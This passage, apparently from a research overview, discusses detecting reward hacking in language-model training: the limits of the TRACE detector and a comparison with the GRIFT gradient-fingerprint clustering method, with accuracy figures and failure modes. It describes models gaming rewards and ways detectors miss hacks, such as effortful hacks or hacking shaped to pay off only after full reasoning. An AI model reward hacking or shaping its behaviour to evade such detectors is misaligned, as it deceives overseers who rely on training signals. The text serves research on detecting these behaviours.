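- It suits open-ended problems. On multiple-choice questions, a model can often guess early without using any planted loophole.
- If the starting policy already hacks, the threshold is too high and the detector becomes less sensitive.
- Adding the score to the reward would probably teach the policy to hack in a way that pays off only after the full reasoning.

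The query can also miss hacks that take real work, because it relies on a hacking agent being able to answer early. An agent that spends 20 commands searching the web for a published fix may not be able to do so.

TRACE scored lower in a later test. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) measured TRACE's F1 at about 60% on programming and on multiple-choice logic problems, and at most 53% in the early steps of a mathematics run. Their own method, GRIFT, calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make a given response more likely, compresses the result into a short list of numbers, and sorts responses into two clusters. Someone then inspects 16 examples from each cluster to decide which contains the hacks. GRIFT reached about 80% on the programming and logic problems and detected hacking from the earliest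 checkpoints in mathematics. But its accuracy fell once more than 90% of the responses were hacks, because the clustering method tends to form groups of similar size and too few honest responses remained to form one.
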